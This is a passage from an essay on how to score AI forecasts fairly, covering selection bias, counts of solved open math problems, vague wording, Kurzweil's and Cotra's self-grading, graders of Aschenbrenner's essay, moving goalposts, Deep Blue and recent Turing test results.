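The last gap concerns breakthroughs that people expected or feared and that did not come. In 2025 one commentator wrote that with six more months of improvement the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. In the same year Miles Brundage, whose defence of Go forecasters appeared in 2016, wrote that AI capabilities able to cause a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive within the year. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marks the first as false and the second as "likely false". Forecasts like these have no anniversary on which anyone brings them up, and when they vanish, what remains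 is a record of people underestimating AI. (Brundage's is hard to score in any case. He forecast the capability, and the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the capability was absent. A warning may also help to prevent what it warns of.)

The unasked questions hide underestimates and the forgotten non-events hide overestimates. There is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### Why the questions favour what is easy to check

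People can bet on a question only if they agree how to settle it, and this shapes what they ask. In 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. To make the bet fair, he defined this as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. This definition, which he called an objective way to say "codes like Taelin", turned a question about general intelligence into one about formal proof.

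The same pressure affects tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked for unsolved mathematical problems to use in one of its benchmarks. According to the version of the request on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, each problem should come with a computer program that can judge proposed solutions, because reading proofs is slow and error-prone even for people. No such program exists for much of important mathematics, or for good management or sound medical advice.

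A program that can settle a bet can also be used to train a model. A developer can have the model attempt a task thousands of times, use the program to mark the attempts, and reinforce whatever worked. Even without training, an agent can produce many candidates and keep the one that passes. Publishing a clear target also attracts effort. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, writes that a link to the statement of an open problem should now be enough to set a model on it, and calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field".

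So forecasters may be asked disproportionately about the milestones AI reaches first. A group that underestimated progress on those milestones but was roughly right about vaguer kinds of work would then seem to have underestimated AI in general. Easily checked milestones don't always come early, though. One person on Taylor's list predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. That forecast is easy to check, and the best score Taylor found was 37.2%.

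### Predictions collected before they fall due

Correcting for selection on the outcome requires a denominator, which is the full set of forecasts, or of possible surprises, from which people draw the ones they remember. One way to build it is to write down people's dated predictions before anyone knows the result. Some forecasters record their own, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra did for 2026. Taylor records other people's every year, covering public figures, company heads and anonymous accounts.

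Taylor judged twelve predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false to some degree. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The exception was Taylor's own 2023 prediction that models would still fail at certain word puzzles that people find easy. The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field, who said that no single system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year.

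This should sober anyone who has mostly heard about experts being overtaken by AI, but it doesn't show that forecasters in general are too excited. Taylor calls the list a convenience sample, meaning it contains what was easy to find, and says that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. People who expect little to happen next year seldom announce it. Half of the twelve forecasts were made in 2025 about 2025, and Taylor seems to have added them to the list in the same post that graded them, when it was already clear how most had turned out. The forecasts for 2026 and later don't have this problem. A reader suggested removing choice altogether by having software gather every testable prediction from about a hundred influential accounts, perhaps starting with benchmark numbers. That would fix the sampling, but it would favor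 questions that are easy to check.

Even a complete collection of predictions can't include what nobody predicted. In 2025, Taylor gathered dozens of predictions about later years. Several were that AI would do impressive mathematics, including one that it would be "essentially dominating human mathematicians within 5 years", but none gave a date for the solution of a Millennium Prize problem.

### Counting solved problems in mathematics

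The other way to build a denominator is to list things that might happen, using a rule that ignores whether they did. Mathematics suits this well because mathematicians keep lists of open problems, but a rule is still needed for which problems to count. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems at will, such as computing some extremely distant digit of pi, and that the vast majority deserve no attention. Including enough of those would bring any success rate close to zero.

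djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then counted the solved ones. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The earlier rate was therefore below one a year, and a "trend continues" baseline would have expected fewer than half a problem in six months. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes a further result from the analysis: of the top 300 problems, 95 were resolved in 2026, 88 of them by AI or by people working with it and seven by people alone.

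A fixed list also makes it possible to test explanations. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. There is therefore no sign that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which one might expect because a single one settles a conjecture and is often simple to verify.

Other lists give very different success rates. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model. The release fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. It included 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance using language models' pairwise comparisons. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* is at the other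 end of the scale. Volunteers choose which of its problems to give their own agents, and Techno | Phil | oSoph puts its successes at two thousand within a few weeks.

| List | AI results | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| djbinder's top 300 | 88 in 2026, some with human help | 29% |
| ProofAtlas's top 500 | 90 in one release, some partial | 18% |
| Problems OpenAI gave its model | 372 in one release, some partial | 9% |
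| Left to Solve | About 2,000 in a few weeks | 3–4% |

These shares show that a count of solved problems alone means little. "AI solved 372 open problems" and "AI failed on nine out of ten" describe the same release. The shares don't show that famous problems are easier for AI, because they cover different periods and very different amounts of effort per problem. Similarly, an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues, but we can't tell whether the fall to 9% reflects a decline in ability without knowing how hard each set was.

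Hindsight may also affect djbinder's ranking, depending on which papers it counts. A solved problem attracts papers about its solution, so counting mentions up to the end of 2026 would push solved problems up the ranking and inflate the share of the top 100 that had been solved. Counting only papers from before the wave would avoid this. A chart from the analysis, which Techno | Phil | oSoph reproduces, shows how the top 100 changed over time, which suggests that djbinder calculated the ranking for successive dates. If so, the ranking avoids most of this bias.

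Choosing which problems to look up before counting mentions is harder to get right, because anyone who draws up that list in late 2026 has read the news. Problems that humans solved long ago are easy to miss because they no longer look like problems. For example, mathematicians finished proving the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture around 2001 and now mostly call it the modularity theorem. Such omissions would make the count of human solutions too low, but they couldn't explain the result. Even if the count had missed two out of every three human solutions since 1992, the true rate would still be under three a year, compared with 32 in six months.

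Lists that people maintain by hand have similar weaknesses. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier, and only the discovery of the old proof was new. Epoch AI has added problems to its own list and removed others, including one that "in hindsight" was not notable enough, and in June 2026 it stopped displaying failed attempts by AI. Each change may be sensible, but someone counting from the current page gets a different denominator from someone using an old copy. ProofAtlas keeps every edition's ranks fixed, including those of problems that have since been solved, and Left to Solve has a "graveyard" of failed attempts. For the October release, a careful scorer would still use ProofAtlas's previous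 edition, because the current one has the same date as OpenAI's announcement.

However carefully djbinder ranked the problems, hindsight still affected his choice of field. He chose to study mathematics because something extraordinary had just happened there. Nobody publishes a similar count for a field where AI solved none of the hundred most-discussed problems, so the 32%, though sound evidence about mathematics, is poor evidence about how fast AI is progressing in general. A denominator for that broader question would also have to include a list of fields, made before anyone knew which ones AI would transform.

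The count can't be used to score forecasters either, because nobody had given probabilities for the 100 problems. The 32 solutions also weren't 32 separate surprises, since most of them had the same cause, which was that models became good at research mathematics. To test forecasters with such a list, someone would have to freeze it in January, ask them how likely each problem was to be solved by December and how many solutions they expected in total, and then score every answer, including those for problems that stayed open.

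## Reading vague forecasts after the outcome is known

Even with a complete list of forecasts, someone has to decide what each one meant before scoring it. Many forecasts are loosely worded, and the person interpreting them usually knows what happened and often cares how the score comes out.

### How loose wording stretches

The first problem is that readers interpret words for probability differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to report a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be invaded. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. AI forecasts use similar phrases. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that people should take the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "extremely seriously". He gave no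 probabilities, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* notes, so one careful reader might take the phrase to mean 10% and another 50%.

| Reading of "extremely seriously" | Squared error if AGI arrives by then | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An admirer who knows the outcome can read Aschenbrenner's forecast as 50% if AGI arrived and 10% if it didn't, which keeps its squared error at or below 0.25. A critic can swap the two readings and keep the error at or above 0.25. Stronger wording is also open to interpretation. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) called a financial crash in AI "if not guaranteed, then highly likely". If no crash comes, the forecast's log score is −2.3 bits when read as 80% and −4.3 bits when read as 95%.

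Undefined adjectives work in much the same way. A 2016 survey of AI researchers, for example, relies heavily on the word "feasible". Another example is a forecast that a video game built around generative AI would "achieve break-out status" in 2025, which gave no sales figure or number of players. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* could still grade it as wrong, because nothing "halfway decent" had appeared. A vague threshold does little harm when the result is nowhere near it. If such a game had sold moderately well, the grader would have had to define "break-out" with the sales already known.

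When a forecast has no date, a scorer may supply one. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an anonymous website that grades public forecasts with the help of AI, has a 2027 entry for the claim that future models will develop a "gears-level understanding" of their own situation. The claim itself has no deadline, so a scorer could never justifiably mark it wrong, even though it could still come true.

Reviewers may also credit a forecast for being right "in spirit". Aschenbrenner said in an interview that "we'll all be in a bunker", meaning that the state would take over AI research. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged this "correct in spirit and wrong in form", because AI companies had signed defence contracts. Almost any forecast could be credited this way, since almost any forecast contains some general idea that came true. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* gives an example.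 Investment in robots was forecast to trail off but doubled, and the review "half-kids" that in AI merely doubling is a kind of trailing off.

Paraphrase can also make a forecast stricter than it was. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, January 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected "fully autonomous AIs" to enter the workforce in 2025, and that this had not happened. Altman had written that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce. A handful of AI agents would satisfy that wording, but probably nothing in 2025 could have satisfied the paraphrase.

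### The defences forecasters use

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over roughly two decades and asked those who had been wrong to explain themselves. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes seven defences. Some experts argued that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that only the timing was off. Others argued that politics is too unpredictable to judge forecasters by, that they had made the right mistake by erring on the safer side, or that an unlikely event had simply happened.

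Any of these can be true, and Christiano's 8% for Olympiad gold is a fair example of the last. But a scorer should be suspicious when they are applied only to wrong forecasts, because forecasters who were right seldom volunteer that they were nearly wrong.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, provides unusually clear examples of the "almost right" and "only the timing was off" arguments. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that in 2009 "people typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies". In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded this as "essentially correct". He counted a phone, a camera, a music player and a headset, added the devices on a nearby desk, and arrived at "close to a dozen". He wrote that processors with several cores would soon take the total past twelve, which treats each core as a separate computer.

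Kurzweil uses the timing defence when discussing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that he would lose the bet if this happened, but argues that his vision of the future would still be the correct one, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries.

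Kurzweil has a point, because marking him simply as wrong ignores that someone who misses by four years has been more accurate than someone who said "never". But the remedy is to measure how many years each forecaster was off by, not to count late arrivals as correct, as Kurzweil does. His predictions for 2009 also had a horizon of only about twelve years, so an event that came three years late took roughly a quarter longer than he expected. Timing was supposed to be his strength, too. He says he began studying trends because inventors mostly fail by launching at the wrong time.

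Scorers can check a loose reading of a forecast by asking whether the forecast was already true under that reading when it was made. In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear", meaning that they would shrink into other objects. Smartphones seem to fit this forecast, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the journalist John Rennie points out that smartphones and pocket computers were already on sale in 2005. If they count, the forecast was already true when Kurzweil made it.

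### Kurzweil's grades for himself and other people's

In January 2010, Kurzweil told a critic that his book had made 108 predictions for 2009 and that 102 were correct or essentially correct. By October he counted 147 predictions in the same book, with 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His success rate fell from 94% to 86%, apparently in large part because he had divided the text differently.

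Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted other people to grade Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers worked for him directly, though only one of them rated every statement. Perhaps five others worked through a volunteering website called Youtopia.

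| Grader | Statements | Correct, to some degree | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | None |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | None |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% |

(For Kurzweil, the table counts "essentially correct" but leaves out "partly correct".)

Other graders have scored Kurzweil more harshly. Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives him 7%, but it grades a different set of predictions, taken from a list on Wikipedia. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong. One reader counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it held and put the figure at 10–20%, but thought Kurzweil would have done better if graded sentence by sentence.

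How a scorer divides the text into predictions affects the score, because Kurzweil often attached a safe claim to a bold one. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and then that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". This is mostly wrong if scored as one prediction but half right if scored as two, and the correct half took little foresight. A volunteer who had marked the second claim as true complained that there was no way to discount it.

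A commenter under Armstrong's results listed other possible reasons for the gap. Kurzweil may have expressed himself badly, so that graders scored something he didn't mean. Graders may not have known about recent products, or Kurzweil may have thought new technologies were more widespread than they were. The words also had no agreed meaning. Another commenter would call something "common" if he wouldn't be surprised to see it, and "typical" if he would be surprised not to. Kurzweil seemed to call a thing common once it was on sale. For example, he defended the claim that people "commonly" used three-dimensional chips while citing analysts who expected one leading type to reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

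The same commenter suggested showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction and counting how many change their minds. This is a good test, but nobody seems to have run it. If most graders changed their minds, ignorance of the facts would explain the gap, whereas if few did, the cause would be the predictions' wording or Kurzweil grading himself generously.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". The criticism of his self-assessment is well supported, since both groups of volunteers scored his predictions much lower than he did. The claim that he was acceptable rests on Armstrong's remark that even 30% is far better than chance, and commenters asked how anyone could calculate chance for predictions like these. A better comparison would be with what other people expected in 1999. One commenter remembered reading the book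 in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right, and a few dozen copies marked this way would make a good baseline.

In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to rate 105 statements in random order, and 34 people returned 3,078 ratings. About 24% were true or weakly true, 65% were false or weakly false, and 10% were undecided. Armstrong told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019. Without that instruction, the pandemic, an outside shock, would have made Kurzweil's predictions that most meetings and most teaching would happen remotely look correct.

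This time the graders' agreement can be measured by the standard deviation of their ratings for each statement. It would be 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly over the five points, and zero if everyone agreed. The average was 0.97, so the graders agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on five statements, most of which predicted fully convincing virtual reality, and they called all five false. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, on the claim that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Whether that was true in 2019 depends on which students you have in mind and how rare "rarely" is.

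People sometimes say that Kurzweil gets the facts right and the dates wrong. This could mean that he is always ten years early, in which case his 1999 predictions for 2019 should be mostly true by 2029. It could also mean that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case they should be mostly true by 2039. An evaluator who chooses which version to test now can learn something in 2029, but one who waits can choose whichever fits. Kurzweil's score will probably rise even if neither version is right, because many of the predictions stay true once they become true.

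### Ajeya Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Cotra, an AI researcher, worded her forecasts much more carefully than Kurzweil. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that AI probably "will be able to do" by 31 December and five that it probably wouldn't. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each task in the first group and about a 20% chance for each in the second. She allowed the AI a budget similar to what a human would charge for the task. If a task was too expensive to test, she would rely on friends who understood current AI well.

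In August she reviewed the list with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The table shows how things stood then, according to Planned Obsolescence, with four and a half months left.

| Area | Task given 80% | August | Task given 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
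| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-like film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel of low quality | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

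The prediction about a mathematics paper was the hardest to score. By August, AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra at first thought her prediction had "clearly fallen". Readers then objected that an agent couldn't explain such a result well enough to write the paper by itself. She finally called the prediction "beaten in spirit", because in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

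The January wording was "From scratch, write a paper that could get published" in a top journal or conference. The paper only has to be good enough to publish, and needn't have been accepted. But the wording specifies a paper, and a theorem with a machine-checked proof isn't one, so on the text alone the objectors were right. Cotra's recollection of what she meant is relevant, but she reported it seven months later, when she knew that the mathematics had gone faster than she expected. Her reading is unlikely to be self-serving, though, because it counts against her own forecast, which gave the task only a 20% chance.

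The birthday party question was clearly worded, but there was no direct evidence to settle it. An AI would have to find a date, invite about 20 guests, keep track of replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. Fable thought that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it. Sol thought that it probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. But she had asked whether AI *could* do it, so the lack of a documented party is only indirect evidence. She also suggested that success might require more setting up, and more spending on computing, than anyone would want for a child's party. Under her January rule, the answer is no if the computing costs more than a human organiser would charge. Somebody could settle the question by giving an agent the task.

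In the wedding case, Cotra reasonably treated the lack of reports as evidence that no AI had planned a wedding alone. Couples would pay for such a service, and she would expect to hear about the first such wedding.

The August versions of other predictions also contain small additions. On *Pokémon*, Cotra argued in August that the fairest way to compare a child and a machine is by the amount of computation each uses, a point that is not in her January text. The verdict doesn't depend on this, since Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours, close to the time a child would need. The August version of the *Slay the Spire 2* prediction compares the AI with a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours". That limit is not in the January text as republished on a forum, though Cotra may have edited the original. The limit makes the task easier, but agents still fell far short of that standard.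 With specialised software around them, they won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher.

Cotra's ten forecasts can look very good or useless depending on how the vague ones are read. If the year had ended in August, three would have been open to interpretation: the party, the visual novel (Cotra suspected that the examples on sale had needed more human work than a one-paragraph prompt) and the paper. Counting the party and the visual novel as done and the paper as not done gives a Brier score of 0.10. Reversing all three gives 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time. Reading all three strictly gives 0.22, and reading all three generously gives 0.16.

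Cotra herself concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. That may well be right, but her estimate relies partly on the generous readings.

### One essay, several verdicts

Several independent graders have assessed Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, so we can compare their judgements of the same claims. They mostly agree that spending on computing and power grew at least as fast as he predicted, and that political events moved more slowly than he predicted or in the opposite direction. His main forecast, AGI by 2027, has not reached its deadline.

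Aschenbrenner predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Jamie Harris, who had the AI model Claude check the claims in Aschenbrenner's essay in March 2026, initially called this the "clearest miss", since the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two didn't seem bad, especially before April. Harris agreed that the rating was a bit harsh. Although no figure had changed, *How did Leopold do?* (2026) now says that revenue "isn't quite as high", and the earlier wording survives only where the commenter quoted it.

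The AI Prophecy Index marks the same forecast as confirmed by adding up all the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, more than $270 billion, and calling it "cloud/AI-driven". This reading fails Rennie's check on Kurzweil, because Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses already had combined revenue of more than $100 billion in 2023, the year before Aschenbrenner wrote. Dubach treats $100 billion as a threshold for Google's AI revenue alone, and says Google had not reached it by May 2026. Much of the disagreement is about which companies' revenue to count and which revenue qualifies as AI revenue.

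The graders had similar facts about China but weighted them differently. *How did Leopold do?* lists espionage among the details that Aschenbrenner got right, and adds that he missed China's ability to innovate independently. Dubach leads with the failure, saying that China caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected it to steal the models. The AI Prophecy Index found a conviction for stealing trade secrets but no public evidence that anyone had taken a complete leading model, and left the question open. These assessments may be compatible, since espionage did happen but does not appear to be how China caught up.

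Aschenbrenner also expected freely downloadable models to fade. One grader, who keeps a running scorecard of his essay, called this the essay's clearest error because such models were only three to six months behind the leaders. The forecast had held up if read more narrowly, as a claim that the very best models would remain proprietary. The grader chose the broad reading on the principle that a forecast should mean what a careful reader in 2024 would have taken it to mean. That rule is sensible, and it favors the broad reading here because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI secrets depends on rivals being unable to get similar models elsewhere. The grader later wondered, though, whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be a fairer verdict.

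### Remedies and their limits

Forecasters can write resolution criteria in advance, as Kurzweil and Kapor did at length for their bet. The criteria settle who gets the money, but the loser can still claim to have been right about what matters, as Kurzweil has already done for 2033. Forecasters also can't foresee every ambiguity. Cotra specified budgets, software and judges but didn't say whether a theorem without a paper would count. Criteria work best alongside a short statement of what the question is meant to measure, so that a later scorer doesn't have to rely only on the forecaster's memory.

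A promise to review forecasts on fixed dates also helps. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks undertook to grade his dated predictions every 1 January for 32 years, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) is the second instalment. He can't quietly drop the failures, but he still grades his own work, and self-graders can raise their scores by using a middle category. In *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, a futurist graded 66% of his own forecasts as correct, well below Kurzweil's 78%. But he graded another 22% as "essentially correct", against Kurzweil's 8%, which brought his total to 88%, slightly above Kurzweil's 86%.

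Several outside graders are better than one, particularly if they don't know who made the forecast, its stated probability or how the others voted. They will still know the outcome, so hindsight bias remains. Adding graders reduces the effect of individual quirks but not of shared attitudes. Armstrong's nine volunteers and the Youtopia group differed by 12 percentage points on the same statements, and adding more people to either group might not have closed the gap.

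AI graders are cheap and can check hundreds of claims, but they make mistakes that a busy reader won't notice. Gemini Deep Think won gold at the 2025 Olympiad by solving five of the six problems, but the AI Prophecy Index credits the gold to AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind system, and says that it required all six. The problem Gemini Deep Think missed is the reason Cotra's prediction about the hardest problem was worth making. In Cotra's review, Fable at first judged that AI had already made a coherent four-minute film, but when she asked both models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for a named example before accepting a "yes" is a good habit with human graders too. Two models may also agree only because they drew on the same web pages.

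When two readings are defensible, a scorer can report the result under each, as with the range from 0.10 to 0.28 for Cotra. The drawback is that readers want a single figure and will tend to quote the one they like. It also helps to separate qualitative claims from numerical ones, as *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* does for the AI Futures Project's own scenario.

Finally, a scorer can leave a forecast undecided. Some forecasts can't be resolved, and forcing a verdict on them adds noise, but how the scorer counts them affects the total. When Armstrong's nine volunteers rated Kurzweil's forecasts, 42% of their ratings were "true", 46% were "false" and 12% were "cannot decide". Kurzweil's success rate is 42% if the undecided ratings count as failures, 48% if the scorer leaves them out, and 54% if they count as successes.

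Leaving out forecasts that can't be graded rewards vagueness. The AI Prophecy Index calculates its "hit rate" from resolved predictions only. A forecaster who makes 100 precise predictions, of which 50 come true, has a hit rate of 50%. If the forecaster instead words the 40 riskiest too loosely to grade, and 30 of those would have been misses, the remaining 60 contain 40 hits and the rate rises to 67%, even though the forecasts are now less useful. A scorer can guard against this by publishing the number of unresolved forecasts next to the hit rate, and by separating those that were too vague to grade from those that were clear but for which the evidence never appeared, since only the vagueness is the forecaster's fault.

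## Moving goalposts and the AI effect

Careful wording protects a forecast only if the judge sticks to it. Often a machine does a task as predicted, but the judge then decides that the task never mattered and asks for a harder one. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016).

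People usually sum up the AI effect with a line by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler wrote in *CV* that his actual words, from around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The popular version is about which research gets called AI, while Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. If such a person judges the forecast "machines will be intelligent by 2030", it can never be scored as true, because each task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it.

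Moving the goalposts can change scores substantially. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of five tasks, another gives each 30%, and machines do all five. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.49. If the judge then decides that two of the tasks didn't need intelligence and marks them as failures, the scores become 0.25 and 0.33. The gap between the forecasters shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08, and the first does no better than someone who said 50% for every task.

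But people are sometimes justified in changing their minds about a test. People use "moving the goalposts" to describe at least three situations, which a scorer should treat differently.

| Situation | Test | How to score the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The result met the written criterion, but someone denies it | The objector can't point to any words, written before the result, that it fails | It came true |
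| The result met the criterion, but the criterion was a poor proxy for what the forecaster meant | The objector accepts the result, has separate evidence that the ability is missing, and can state a better criterion | It came true, and the better criterion becomes a new forecast |
| Nobody fixed the criterion | Two well-informed people could read the original wording and disagree about whether the result meets it | Undecided, or scored under each reading |

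An objection to a poor proxy is more convincing if the objector raised it before the result.

### What Deep Blue showed about chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program made only for chess would beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times report, quotes Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

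There is a good case for Hofstadter's revision, even though it sounds like a perfect example of the AI effect. He said openly that he had changed his mind, and there was evidence besides the game itself. Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could only produce very good moves. It couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. So people had learned that a machine can play chess superbly without general intelligence, which Hofstadter compared to flying without flapping your wings.

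The 1979 forecast was still wrong, and Davis considered it "thoroughly disproved". But he also argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won the match by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later, which removed that piece of evidence, but Davis had allowed for this. His main point, that Deep Blue couldn't reason abstractly, still held.

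The philosopher John Searle rejected Deep Blue on other grounds. He said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. His view may be reasonable, but it can't serve as a revised test because no chess result could have counted against it. A machine could at least meet Hofstadter's new standard, music or literature "at an artistic level", but he didn't say who would judge. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the next "arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, or a tax form that doesn't lead to an audit.

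Forecasters can concede that they were wrong and still argue about what the result means. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted having told students a year earlier that computers wouldn't challenge the best chess players for many years, before discussing whether the machine was intelligent. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within a decade, also conceded that he had been wrong, but he willingly called what Deep Blue did "thinking". A scorer who let the argument about thinking decide the result would have rated Simon's forecast too highly and might not have marked Hofstadter's as wrong.

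### Has a machine passed the Turing test?

The Turing test, the most famous bar for machine intelligence, has never had a single agreed form. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The bar is therefore the rate at which a man can pass as a woman, which needn't be half the time.

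Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. That means the machine would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the experiments that came closest to settling the matter, most of which first appeared in 2025. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously, then chose which was the human. In the main studies, 126 students and 158 online participants played 1,023 games with five-minute chats. A later study used 15 minutes. Some models received only brief instructions, while others were also given a "persona", which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows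 internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiments included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
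| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators did no better than chance. By that standard, the models with a persona passed. By Turing's 30% threshold, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed even without a persona. But 30% looks like a very low bar, because ELIZA reached 27% among the online participants.

The 50% bar is also weak because a system passes if a statistical test finds no shortfall from 50%, and with few games the test can miss a real one. GPT-4.5 without a persona fooled online participants in 32 of 76 games, or 42%, which was not significantly different from chance. Jones and Bergen recognized the problem and included ELIZA partly to check that their interrogators could spot a machine at all. The problem doesn't affect the result for GPT-4.5 with a persona, because interrogators judged it to be the human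 significantly more often than they chose the real person.

Whether it is fair to reject these results depends on which forecast is being scored. Turing predicted that after five minutes of questioning, ordinary interrogators would identify the machine correctly at most 70% of the time. The experiments met those terms, so it is inaccurate to say that no machine has done what he predicted. He was wrong only about the date, by roughly 25 years.

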